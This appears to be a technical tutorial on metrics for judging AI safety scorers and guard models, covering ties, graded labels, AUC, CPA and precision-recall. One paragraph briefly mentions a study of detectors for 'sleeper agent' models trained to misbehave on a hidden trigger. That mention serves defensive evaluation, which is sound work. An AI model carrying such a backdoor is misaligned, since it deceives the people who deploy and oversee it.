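The same scorer has a higher correlation on a set with many extreme items than on a set where most items are similar. Suppose each score equals the label plus a random error that is unrelated to the label, and ignore the fact that some scores would fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If σy is the standard deviation of the labels and σe that of the errors, then

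r = σy / √(σy² + σe²).

With σe = 0.2, r is 0.86 when the labels are as spread out as those of the ten example items (σy = 0.34). It falls to 0.45 if the labels are close together (σy = 0.1) and rises to 0.93 if half are 0 and half are 1 (σy = 0.5). The mean squared error is 0.04 in all three cases. Rank correlations change in the same direction, because random errors are more likely to reverse the order of two items with similar labels, and most pairs are like this when the labels are close together.

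*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that a high correlation usually reflects success at telling apart systems of very different quality. ROUGE-1, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary, had a correlation near 0 with human judgements when the systems had nearly equal scores. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o's marks for open-ended Japanese questions had almost no correlation with human marks. The human marks were all near 25% correct, and this narrow range may explain part of the result. But there were only four such questions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

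Correlations from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable, and a researcher who reports one should also give the standard deviation of the labels. Dropping borderline items widens the spread of the remaining labels, which can raise the correlation even when the scorer hasn't changed.

### What to do with ties

Ties are common in safety data. Two replies tie if they have the same label, the same score, or both. On a scale with five or ten points, many replies must share a value, and finer scales reduce ties less than their number of points would suggest.

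In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured ties in the scores that three LLM judges gave 15,406 replies for general quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, mostly multiples of five. Two randomly chosen replies had the same score 10% to 14% of the time, as often as they would on a scale with seven to ten equally used levels.

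Researchers treat ties in several ways:

- Tau-a divides C − D by the number of all pairs, including ties. A tie adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator.
- Tau-b divides C − D by √(pairs with different labels × pairs with different scores). This is the sign version of the general formula above, and it makes a value of 1 possible when the labels and scores tie on exactly the same pairs.
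- Strict concordance counts a tie as a failure.
- Non-reversal counts a tie as a success, so only a pair in the wrong order lowers it.

The choice can reverse a comparison between a fine-grained scorer and a coarse one. Suppose an operator converts scorer B's scores to yes-or-no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. The verdicts put the 25 pairs between the groups in the right order and tie the other 20. Scorer A gives the same verdicts at a threshold of 0.75.

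| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B | Yes-or-no verdict from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict concordance | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| Non-reversal | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Tau-a | 1 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Tau-b | 1 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0.515 | 0.87 |

Coarse output hides both B's mistakes and A's correct distinctions. A's non-reversal rate does not fall when the verdict discards its whole ordering within each group. A scorer that gave every item the same score would also have a non-reversal rate of 100%.

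Spearman's rho gives tied items the average of the ranks they occupy. When ten items have ten different labels and a scorer can only output yes or no, rho cannot exceed 0.87. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which compared LLM judges with experts mostly on a 0-to-2 scale, warns that ties cap rho and make it unstable in small samples. If the labels have only two classes and no scores tie, rho is a rescaled AUC.

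Gondara and colleagues found that tau-a can be higher for one format while tau-b is higher for the other. The table shows their results for the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so the values measure agreement between models, not agreement with human opinion.

| Format | Random pairs with tied scores | Tau-a | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50% | 0.222 | 0.548 |
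| 1 to 5 | 24% | 0.344 | 0.527 |
| 0 to 100 | 14% | 0.384 | 0.515 |

Gondara and colleagues prefer tau-a for choosing the best reply to a prompt. The accept-or-reject format left several replies tied for first place in 78% of prompts, so someone who needs one reply must pick among them at random. A random pick orders a tied pair correctly half the time, so the pair's expected contribution to C − D is 0, the value tau-a gives it. The same reasoning applies to a moderator who can review only some of the flagged replies.

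Ties among the labels raise a different problem, because a scorer should tie two equally harmless replies. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six items, four of which have the same label. One scorer ties those four and swaps the other two, so it gets one pair in 15 wrong. Another gives all six items different scores, which wrongly separates the four equal items, but it orders the remaining pairs correctly. Tau-a is 0.47 for the first scorer and 0.60 for the second, while tau-b is almost the same for both (0.78 and 0.77). Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a correctly predicted tie as a success, so that the first scorer gets 93% of pairs right and the second 60%.

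When most labels tie, their measure rewards a scorer that gives every item the same score. On English-to-German translations, where 53% of pairs had equal human scores, such a scorer reached 53.4%, and the best of the 17 real scorers reached only 60.5%. The same would happen on a safety test set in which most replies are labelled 0.

Tau-b is also undefined when all the scores in a group tie, because the formula divides 0 by 0. Researchers who compute it separately for each source sentence or prompt usually leave such groups out of the average. A scorer that gives tied scores throughout the difficult groups can therefore get a higher average. Deutsch and colleagues compared MaTESe, a translation scorer with many ties, with Metric-X, which has few. MaTESe's average tau-b was higher, 0.281 against 0.270, but it covered 773 groups and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 groups, Metric-X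 averaged 0.296.

A researcher can reduce ties in an LLM judge's scores by averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of using only the most likely rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this average could often identify the better reply when the most likely ratings tied.

### SafeAtlas-VL: where the order can be trusted

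A finer score is useful only if its small differences match differences people recognise. *SafeAtlas-VL* tested this for a guard model that judges images, requests about images, and replies to those requests.

Its labels for requests and replies come from three other guard models. Qwen3Guard takes only the text as input and classifies it as safe, controversial or unsafe. GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 also take the image as input and classify the content as safe or unsafe. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations of outputs. The researchers applied the three models to two datasets that already had safe or unsafe labels, and calculated the share of unsafe items for each combination. They then merged combinations with similar shares into five levels, reserving the lowest and highest levels for combinations in which all three models agreed.

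| Level | Unsafe requests | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The steady rise does not independently confirm the order, because the researchers used these same shares to form the levels. Like most guard-model scores, the levels also express probability rather than severity. Image labels are different because two GPT models rated each image, and the researchers kept only the images on which both models agreed. A middle level therefore indicates disagreement about a request but not about an image.

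Human comparisons give better evidence. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of items and judged which item was riskier or whether the two were equally risky. When the labels were one level apart, the annotators agreed with their order 61.8% of the time and reversed it 15.8% of the time. When the labels were at least two levels apart, they agreed 80.2% of the time and reversed the order 5.8% of the time.

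The guard model turns the five levels into a score from 0 to 100. After training a model to name the level, the researchers froze it and added a small component called an ordinal head, which works as follows:

1. The head reduces the model's internal state for an item to a single number, r (unrelated to Pearson's r).
2. It compares r with four learned thresholds, β1 < β2 < β3 < β4. The probability that the item is above level k is σ(r − βk), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.
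3. The differences between successive probabilities give the probability of each level.
4. The score is 100 × (μ − 1)/4, where μ is the average level weighted by these probabilities. This equals 100 times the mean of the four probabilities from step 2.

If those four probabilities are 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, the score is 56.25 and the most likely level is the third. To reflect the blurred boundaries between levels, the researchers also spread each training label over the neighbouring levels. An item at level 3 had a target of about 53% for level 3, 22% for each of levels 2 and 4, and 1.5% for each of levels 1 and 5. But the predicted distribution depends on a single number, so two items with the same score always have the same distribution. The head therefore cannot distinguish an item that is probably borderline from one that is either harmless or gravely unsafe.

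To test the scores, five annotators compared 600 pairs of items, grouped by the difference between the two items' scores. Their most common answer for each pair was the reference.

| Difference in score | Higher-scoring item riskier | Equal risk | Lower-scoring item riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
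| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The first column is strict concordance, and the first two columns add up to non-reversal, which rises from 71.9% to 97.3%. Among pairs less than five points apart, the annotators called the risk equal more often than they agreed with the scores. When they saw a difference, the scores put the pair in the right order only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. For pairs at least 15 points apart, the order was right at least 92% of the time.

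An average over all pairs would hide this pattern. If the five rows are weighted equally, the average concordance is 72%, which is far too high for the closest pairs and far too low for the most distant ones. The average would also change with the mix of items, because a set of similar replies contains more close pairs. Someone who sorts replies by this score can rely on a 70 being riskier than a 40, but should treat a 62 and a 60 as tied.

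Deutsch and colleagues choose a threshold for how close two scores must be to count as a tie. They try every possible threshold and keep the one that gives the most correct pairs, including correct ties. This threshold may not work as well on new data. For Chinese-to-English translation, the best threshold on one year's test set worked poorly on the next year's, perhaps because the share of tied human scores had risen from 23% to 41%.

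### Agreement with human levels, and what the most common answer omits

The five annotators also assigned a level to each of 600 other items. *SafeAtlas-VL* compared their most common answer for each item with the original label and with the prediction of its largest guard model, which has eight billion parameters.

| Agreement with the annotators | Original labels | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level | 52.5% | 59.8% |
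| Within one level | 83.8% | 91.7% |
| MAE, in levels | 0.655 | 0.510 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.734 | 0.806 |

The model agreed with people better than its training labels did. This is plausible, since a model trained on many items can average out some of the three guard models' individual mistakes. It still gave a different level from the annotators on two items in five. On a separate test set, it matched the guard models' labels 71.5% of the time, so a developer who tested it only against labels of that kind would probably overestimate how well it agrees with people.

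Using the most common answer of five annotators as the reference label also loses the number who gave it. An item with five votes for level 3 gets the same label as one with two votes for level 3 and one each for levels 1, 2 and 5. If two annotators choose level 1 and one each chooses levels 3, 4 and 5, the label is level 1, although most annotators chose level 3 or higher. If two choose level 1, two choose level 5 and one chooses level 3, there is no single most common answer, and leaving such items out would remove some of the most disputed ones from the test.

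*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two replies can have the same most likely rating from an LLM judge even though one rating is much less certain. For human labels, *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends grouping items by the share of raters who chose the majority or median label, and measuring agreement separately in each group. Where two raters disagree, a scorer can match at most one of them, but even a random scorer agrees with them at least as often as they agree with each other. A dataset with many disputed items can therefore make a poor scorer look as reliable as a human rater.

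## Area under the curve when a graded label is cut in two

AUC, like rho and tau, depends only on the order of the scores, but it needs two-class reference labels. A researcher with graded labels must therefore choose where to cut them in two before computing AUC.

### From scores to a curve and an area

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the true positive rate (TPR), the share of unsafe items that the scorer flags, against the false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe items that it flags. Each decision threshold gives one point on the curve.

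With a label cut of 0.5, items 1 to 5 of the ten-item dataset are safe and items 6 to 10 are unsafe. The curve for scorer C then takes four steps to build:

1. Sort the items by score, from highest to lowest.
2. Start with a threshold so high that C flags nothing. Both rates are 0.
3. Lower the threshold past one item at a time. The curve goes up by 1/5 if the item is unsafe and right by 1/5 if it is safe. Items with the same score enter together, which gives a diagonal line if they come from both classes.
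4. Stop when C flags everything. Both rates are then 1.

| Decision threshold | Items flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 5 to 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.00 | all ten | 1 | 1 |

The curve misses only a corner of the unit square, with an area of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so C's AUC is 0.96. The corner corresponds to one pair of items: item 5, which is safe, scores 0.55, and item 6, which is unsafe, scores 0.45. Every pair of one unsafe and one safe item takes up an equal share of the square, so AUC is also a count of pairs:

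AUC = (pairs in which the unsafe item scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (number of unsafe items × number of safe items).

AUC is the probability that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 on average for random scores. For C it is 24/25.

Counting ties as half penalises a scorer that answers only yes or no. If an operator converts C's scores to verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, 16 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, eight tie and one is wrong, so AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.80. A guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can therefore have a lower AUC than one that returns a probability, even if both flag the same texts.

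### What AUC leaves out

AUC does not depend on the order of items within each class. Scorer B has an AUC of 1.00 when the labels are cut at 0.5, even though it ranks the items within each class in reverse order.

The size of the difference between two labels also doesn't affect the AUC. At a cut of 0.5, a pair labelled 0.51 and 0.49 counts as much as a pair labelled 0.95 and 0.05. Raters might easily reverse the order of the first pair on another day, but misordering it lowers a scorer's AUC just as much. The gap between scores doesn't matter either, so a scorer that separates the classes by 0.001 can have the same AUC as one that separates them by 0.9.

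AUC also does not show where to set the decision threshold. Scorer A has an AUC of 1.00, yet it flags all ten items at a threshold of 0.5. Gneiting and Walz (2021), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, describe AUC as a measure of potential predictive ability for this reason, and note that other methods are needed to judge a scorer's actual value in a given use. One way to choose a threshold from the curve, described by Inácio and colleagues, is to maximise the Youden index, TPR − FPR. For scorer C, with the label cut at 0.5, thresholds of 0.70 and 0.30 both give an index of 0.8. The lower threshold catches every unsafe item but raises a false alarm, and the index does not favour it over the higher one.

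### A different label cut can reverse the ranking

At a label cut of 0.5, B has a higher AUC than C, 1.00 against 0.96. Lowering the cut to 0.4 makes item 5 unsafe. B gave that item its lowest score, so B now ranks four of the 24 pairs wrongly and its AUC drops to 0.83. C's AUC rises to 1.00, because the two items it swapped are now in the same class, where their order doesn't count. Raising the cut to 0.6 has the same effect on both AUCs, because it makes item 6 safe, and B gave that item its highest score.

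The ten labels allow nine different cuts.

| Label cut between | Safe items | Unsafe items | Pairs | AUC of B | AUC of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 and 0.15 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 and 0.20 | 3 | 7 | 21 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 and 0.45 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.55 and 0.80 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
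| 0.80 and 0.85 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 and 0.90 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

B is ahead at only one of the nine cuts, the one at the middle of the scale, which many researchers would choose by default. Scorer A has an AUC of 1.00 at every cut because it makes no ranking errors.

### Averaging over all the cuts gives Spearman's rho

A researcher with no reason to prefer one cut can average the AUCs over all of them. If each cut's weight is its number of pairs, i(n − i) for a cut that leaves i of the n items below it, the average has a simple relation to Spearman's rho. When no labels and no scores tie,

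weighted average AUC = (rho + 1)/2.

The proof follows from counting pairs:

1. AUC at a given cut, multiplied by that cut's weight, is the number of correctly ordered pairs with one item on each side of the cut.
2. Number the items by label, from 1 to n. Exactly k − j cuts separate item j from a higher-labelled item k, so adding up all the cuts counts this pair k − j times. The total over all pairs is T = n(n² − 1)/6, which is also the sum of the weights.
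3. Let R be the part of T that comes from correctly ordered pairs and W the part that comes from wrongly ordered ones. The weighted average AUC is R/T. Since R + W = T, this equals ½[1 + (R − W)/T].
4. In R − W, each pair adds the label rank of the item with the higher score and subtracts the label rank of the other. If item k has score rank q, it outscores q − 1 items and n − q items outscore it. Its label rank k therefore enters the sum 2q − n − 1 times, and R − W = Σ k(2q − n − 1).
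5. The mean rank is (n + 1)/2, so this sum is twice the sum of the products of the two ranks' deviations from their means. T is twice the sum of squared deviations of the ranks. Their ratio is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, which is rho.

For ten items, the weights add up to 165. C misorders only one pair, at one cut, so its average is 1 − 1/165 = 0.994, which corresponds to its rho of 0.988. B's correctly ordered pairs add up to 125, so its average is 125/165 = 0.758, which corresponds to its rho of 0.515. Rho puts C well ahead of B because it takes account of all the cuts, and B does well only at the middle one.

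### ROC movies and the coefficient of predictive ability

Gneiting and Walz use this average to extend ROC analysis to graded labels. They compute the ROC curve for every possible cut and show the curves one after another as a "ROC movie". The weighted average of these curves is the universal ROC curve, and the area under it is the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA).

The definition also covers labels that repeat, such as severity levels. With m distinct labels there are m − 1 cuts, and the weight of each is again the number of items below it times the number above it, divided by the sum of these products over all cuts. CPA is the share of correctly ordered pairs when each pair is weighted by how many levels apart its labels are. A pair of replies at levels 4 and 0 counts four times as much as a pair at levels 4 and 3. With only two classes, the single cut has all the weight, so CPA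 equals ordinary AUC.

Tied labels keep rho below 1 when the scores are all different, but a scorer that separates two classes perfectly still has a CPA of 1.

Giving every cut the same weight is simpler, but the result then depends on which set of numbers is the reference. Suppose four items, ordered from lowest label to highest, have score ranks of 2, 3, 1 and 4. The unweighted average of the three AUCs is 0.72, but swapping the scores and labels lowers it to 0.69. CPA is 0.70 either way. Gneiting and Walz give this symmetry, which holds when there are no ties, as one reason for their weights.

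The C index is an alternative that counts every pair with different labels equally. Like CPA, it equals AUC for two classes, but without ties it is the pairwise concordance, so it corresponds to Kendall's tau instead of rho. For B, the C index is 0.56 and CPA is 0.76.

CPA depends less than the C index on how finely people grade the items. Gneiting and Walz consider scores and labels that follow a joint normal distribution. If the correlation between them is 0.8, cutting the labels at the median gives an AUC of 0.883. With the uncut labels, CPA is 0.893 and the C index is 0.795. Moving from binary to finely graded labels could therefore lower the C index by almost 0.09 with no change in the scorer, while CPA would rise by only 0.01.

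The number of cuts can be very large. Gneiting and Walz apply their method to more than 20 million rain forecasts with 35,993 distinct outcomes, and show only 401 of the possible curves. CPA can be computed from ranks alone, without any curves.

CPA's main weakness for safety work is that it gives the most weight to the cut that splits the items into equal halves, whatever the labels there mean. Suppose a large test set has distinct labels and 90% of its items are nearly harmless. About 97% of the weight then goes to cuts within that 90%, so CPA mostly measures how well the scorer separates almost harmless replies from slightly less harmless ones. A scorer could be poor at recognising grave harm and still have a high CPA on this set.

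### Choosing the weights by hand

Wang and Chang (2011), in *Evaluating the diagnostic powers of variables and their linear combinations*, address the same problem in medicine but let the researcher choose the weights. Their example is glycosylated haemoglobin, a continuous blood measure used to diagnose diabetes. Health organisations set the diagnostic cut and may revise it as knowledge advances. Each revision changes the AUC of every test checked against the old cut.

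Their measure, AUC_I, averages AUC(c), the AUC at label cut c, using a weight function f(c) whose total weight is 1:

AUC_I = ∫ AUC(c) f(c) dc.

For ordered levels, the integral becomes a sum over the possible cuts. If all the weight is on one cut, AUC_I is the ordinary AUC for that cut. Wang and Chang suggest three weight functions: equal weight within one standard deviation of the centre of the labels, a normal curve with the labels' mean and standard deviation, and a smoothed version of the labels' own distribution. They advise against putting much weight near the ends of the scale, where people rarely put a cut.

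In the ten-item dataset, the cuts within one standard deviation run from 0.16 to 0.84, and each gets equal weight. B's AUC_I is 0.84 and C's is 0.99. B does better on AUC_I than on CPA because AUC_I depends on the numerical gaps between labels. Half of the scale lies in the two wide gaps from 0.20 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.80, where B's AUC is 0.83. Narrowing those gaps would not change CPA.

Wang and Chang call AUC_I independent of the cut, but it depends on the weight function. This is useful because a researcher can choose weights that match real uncertainty about the cut. If a policy team is unsure whether the cut should be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 and gives these values weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, AUC_I is 0.92 for B and 0.98 for C. Using a smoothed version of the labels' distribution as the weight function is less suitable for a test set of mostly harmless replies, because it concentrates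 the weight near 0.

### A high AUC can hide many false alarms

All these averages include decision thresholds that no operator would use. A chatbot that blocked 30% of harmless replies would be unusable, yet false positive rates above 0.3 make up 70% of the ROC graph's width.

Two more invented scorers, D and E, show the problem because they make different errors but both have an AUC of 0.95. D gives 90% of the unsafe items higher scores than any safe item and scatters the other 10% at random among the safe ones. E gives 5% of the safe items, such as crime novels full of violent words, higher scores than any unsafe item, and gives every other safe item a lower score than any unsafe item.

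| Scorer | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | TPR at an FPR of 1% | TPR at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.95 | 90% | 90% | 90.5% |
| E | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An operator who can accept false alarms on 1% of safe texts should choose D, since E would catch nothing. At 5%, E is better. The TPR at a fixed FPR directly measures what the operator needs to know. The researcher sets the threshold so that the scorer flags the chosen share of safe texts, then reports the share of unsafe texts it catches.

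The forum post *PSA* urges researchers who build detectors for misaligned AI to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and to plot the ROC curve with logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible. The recommendation comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that reliably exposes one person in 1,000 and guesses about everyone else is a serious threat, whereas one that does slightly better than chance on everyone is not, even if their AUCs are equal. The post also discusses an Anthropic study of detectors for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only on a certain trigger. The detectors' AUCs were all between about 97% and 99%, so the AUC was of little use for comparing them.

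Measuring a very low FPR requires many safe test items. With 1,000 of them, an FPR of 0.001 is a single false alarm, so one unusual text can change the result. In the ten-item dataset, a label cut of 0.5 leaves five safe items, so the FPR can only be a multiple of 0.2.

Borderline labels can affect the TPR at a low FPR even more than they affect AUC. At a label cut of 0.5, B catches every unsafe item without a false alarm. At 0.6, item 6 counts as safe but has the highest score, so B catches no unsafe items without a false alarm. Relabelling this one item lowers the TPR from 100% to 0%, but AUC only from 1.00 to 0.83. A researcher who finds a poor TPR at a low FPR should read the highest-scoring "safe" items before concluding that the scorer is at fault, as some may have labels just below the cut.

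### Precision and the dispute over rare unsafe items

Neither AUC nor the TPR at a fixed FPR depends on how common unsafe items are. Inácio and colleagues count this as an advantage, since researchers can estimate both rates from a test set with an artificial mix. But a moderator who reads flagged texts also needs to know the precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe. If π is the share of unsafe items in the whole set, then

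precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, precision is 99% if half the texts are unsafe, 48% if one in 100 is, and 8% if one in 1,000 is. At 8% precision, about 11 of every 12 flagged texts are harmless.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for the TPR. Researchers usually estimate the area under it with average precision. They take the precision at the threshold that just includes each unsafe item, then average these values. Perfect separation gives 1. Random scores give about π, the share of unsafe items. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) confirms in simulations that the area for random scores rises with the share of positive items, while AUC stays centred on 0.5.

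Scorers D and E both have an AUC of 0.95 in two large datasets, one with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items and one with only 1% unsafe items. In the balanced dataset, D has a precision-recall area of 0.97 and E has 0.85. In the dataset with 1% unsafe items, D has 0.90 and E has 0.09.

Results like these are why many researchers prefer precision-recall area when unsafe items are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that the FPR divides false alarms by the number of all safe items, so it can be low even when there are many false alarms. *VAE-Inf* (2026), citing a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier, adds that a large improvement in finding rare items may hardly change AUC. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compares methods for predicting missing connections in networks, found that AUC and precision-recall area often ranked the methods quite differently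 when negative cases outnumbered positive ones by ten to one. It recommends precision-recall area as the first choice.

For example, *MATA-Former & SIICU* (Zheng, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used intensive-care data to compare models that predict 360 clinical risks, with fewer than 1% of labels positive. An older model, Doctor AI, had an AUC of 0.960 and a precision-recall area of 0.205. The paper's own model, MATA-Former, had a lower AUC (0.932) but a higher precision-recall area (0.428). The risk ranked highest was correct 33% of the time for Doctor AI and 50% for MATA-Former, so a doctor who reads only the top of the list would be better off with MATA-Former.

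McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that precision-recall area is better for rare classes. They prove that the two areas differ in how they weight false positives:

- AUC = 1 − the average of FPR(t)
- precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × the average of FPR(t)/F(t)

Both averages set the threshold t to the score of each unsafe item in turn, and F(t) is the share of all items that score above t. F(t) is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives mistakes there more weight.

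Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and a scorer ranks a safe reply just above an unsafe one. Correcting their order raises AUC by 1/9,900, or about 0.0001, wherever they are in the ranking. Average precision, a measure of precision-recall area, rises by 0.05 if they are the two highest-scoring replies, but by only 0.000004 if they are at positions 501 and 502 and the unsafe one is the last of the ten. Precision-recall area therefore barely reflects progress on dangerous replies that the scorer rates as fairly harmless, and these errors may be the most important to fix.

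McDermott and colleagues also warn that selecting models by precision-recall area can favour groups with more positives. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, and a model started with an AUC of about 0.85 in both. Choosing changes that raised the precision-recall area mainly improved the model for the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment the AUC for the 1% group fell. Choosing changes by AUC improved the model for both groups together. On four real datasets, where the groups' rates were closer, the effect was weaker and the results were mixed. By the same reasoning, developers who select a guard model by precision-recall area could neglect topics or languages in which harm is rare.

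The two sides disagree more about the implications of the mathematics than about the mathematics itself. McDermott and colleagues accept precision-recall area where only the highest-scoring items matter and false positives are wasteful, as when chemists can test only a few candidate drugs. Those conditions fit a moderator who has time to read fifty texts a day, but not a filter meant to catch nearly every dangerous reply. The rarity of unsafe items alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer precision-recall area, and the intended use is a better one.

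A team with a fixed limit on the share of false alarms may need neither area under the curve. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both for a task with such a limit, and instead maximises recall within it. For a moderation team that accepts at most one harmless text in every five it reads, the equivalent measure is recall (TPR) at 80% precision.

### Repeating the evaluation at several label cuts

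A sweep over label cuts shows whether a result depends on the cut. The researcher lists the plausible cuts before looking at the scores, computes the chosen measure for every scorer at each cut, and reports the results with the numbers of safe and unsafe items. In the ten-item dataset, a sweep from 0.4 to 0.6 would show that B leads C only for cuts between 0.45 and 0.55.

AUC is less reliable when the cut is near either end of the scale, because one class becomes very small. In the simulations of *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, random scorers with AUCs above 0.5 exceeded it by as much as 0.25 on average. An average excess of 0.25 would be expected if the smaller class had only one item. An AUC of 0.75 at an extreme cut may therefore be due to chance.

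Zheng and colleagues trained MATA-Former on intensive-care data with graded labels, which equal 1 while a patient has a given condition and decline smoothly towards 0 with distance in time from it. For testing, they varied the label cut from 0.3 to 0.9. Raising the cut removes the hours around an episode from the positive class until little more than the episode itself remains. The area under the precision-recall curve changed by less than 0.013 across this range. The top-ranked risk was correct in a smaller share of cases as the cut rose, which is expected because a higher cut leaves fewer positive labels.

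They conclude that the model has learned how risk changes gradually rather than one particular cut. The small change supports this for precision-recall area, but they varied the cut for only one model, so we can't tell whether MATA-Former would outperform its rivals at every cut. Their middle labels also come from a time-based formula, whereas human harm ratings can be borderline because raters disagree or lack context. A scorer whose results stay stable across cuts on smooth labels could still be unstable on those ratings.

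## Why the measures rank the same scorers differently

MAE, Spearman's rho, AUC and accuracy rank scorers A, B and C in four different orders. Accuracy is the share of items on which the scorer's verdict matches the binary label.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 | C, B, A |
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 0.515 | 0.988 | A, C, B |
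| AUC, label cut at 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | A and B tie, then C |
| Accuracy, label cut and decision threshold at 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 80% | B, C, A |

Each scorer comes first or joint first on at least one measure and last on another because each distorts the labels in a different way. A squeezes all the scores into the upper half of the scale, B reverses the order within each class, and C swaps two neighbours on either side of the label cut. Without its distortion, each scorer would match the labels exactly, with an MAE of 0 and perfect results on the other measures, so the differences in the table depend only on how much each distortion affects each measure.

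### Three causes of disagreement

A's scores are offset and compressed relative to the labels. This raises MAE and lowers accuracy but does not affect rho or AUC, because A's scores rise whenever the labels do. When all of a scorer's errors have the same sign, as A's do, MAE and bias measure the same fault. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes this overlap in LLM judges that mark answers more leniently than human experts. The experts' scores were often negative and a lenient judge's were closer to zero, so leniency automatically increased the judge's average distance from the experts' scores.

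Scorer B misorders items within a class. This doesn't affect AUC or accuracy, because B puts every item on the correct side of 0.5. It does lower rho, and it raises MAE because the classes are wide enough for B to be off by 0.40 on four items.

C is off by only 0.10 on two items, but they are next to the label cut, so its accuracy drops by 20 percentage points. If C had instead swapped the scores of items 8 and 10, whose labels are 0.85 and 0.95, its MAE would still be 0.02 and its rho would fall to 0.95, but its AUC and accuracy would be perfect. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, MAE and signed bias for LLM judges. Readers can detect the first two faults from those four figures, but they can detect C's only after someone has chosen a cut.

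How much a fault matters depends on what the operator does with the scores. The next table shows how the three scorers do on four tasks. For the last task, suppose model X wrote items 6 and 7 and model Y wrote items 9 and 10, so Y's replies are more harmful by 0.25 on average.

| Task | Correct result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average harm of all ten items | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
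| Block items scored above 0.5 | no errors | 5 false alarms | no errors | 1 false alarm, 1 miss |
| Review the three highest-scoring items (average label) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Compare models (Y's average minus X's) | +0.25 | +0.125 | −0.25 | +0.30 |

A is the worst choice for estimating average harm. It is also the worst for blocking unless someone moves the threshold. It works well for choosing what to review, and it ranks the two models correctly, though it halves the gap between them. B blocks perfectly. It also gets the overall average right, because its errors cancel out over the full set. They don't cancel out within one model's replies, so B rates the more harmful model as safer.

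C causes problems only when it is used to block content, and how serious they are depends on what the label cut represents. If a law or written policy puts the cut between items 5 and 6, C has let a forbidden reply through. If a researcher chose 0.5 for convenience, C has mixed up two replies that are almost equally harmful, and moving the cut slightly would remove both mistakes.

### AUC and accuracy have different scales

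Published results often show an AUC well above the same scorer's accuracy. Some of this gap would exist even with the best possible threshold. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe items follow two normal curves with the same standard deviation, and the means are d′ standard deviations apart. If the classes are equally large, the best threshold is halfway between the means, and

best accuracy = Φ(d′/2),

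where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. AUC compares two scores at a time. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

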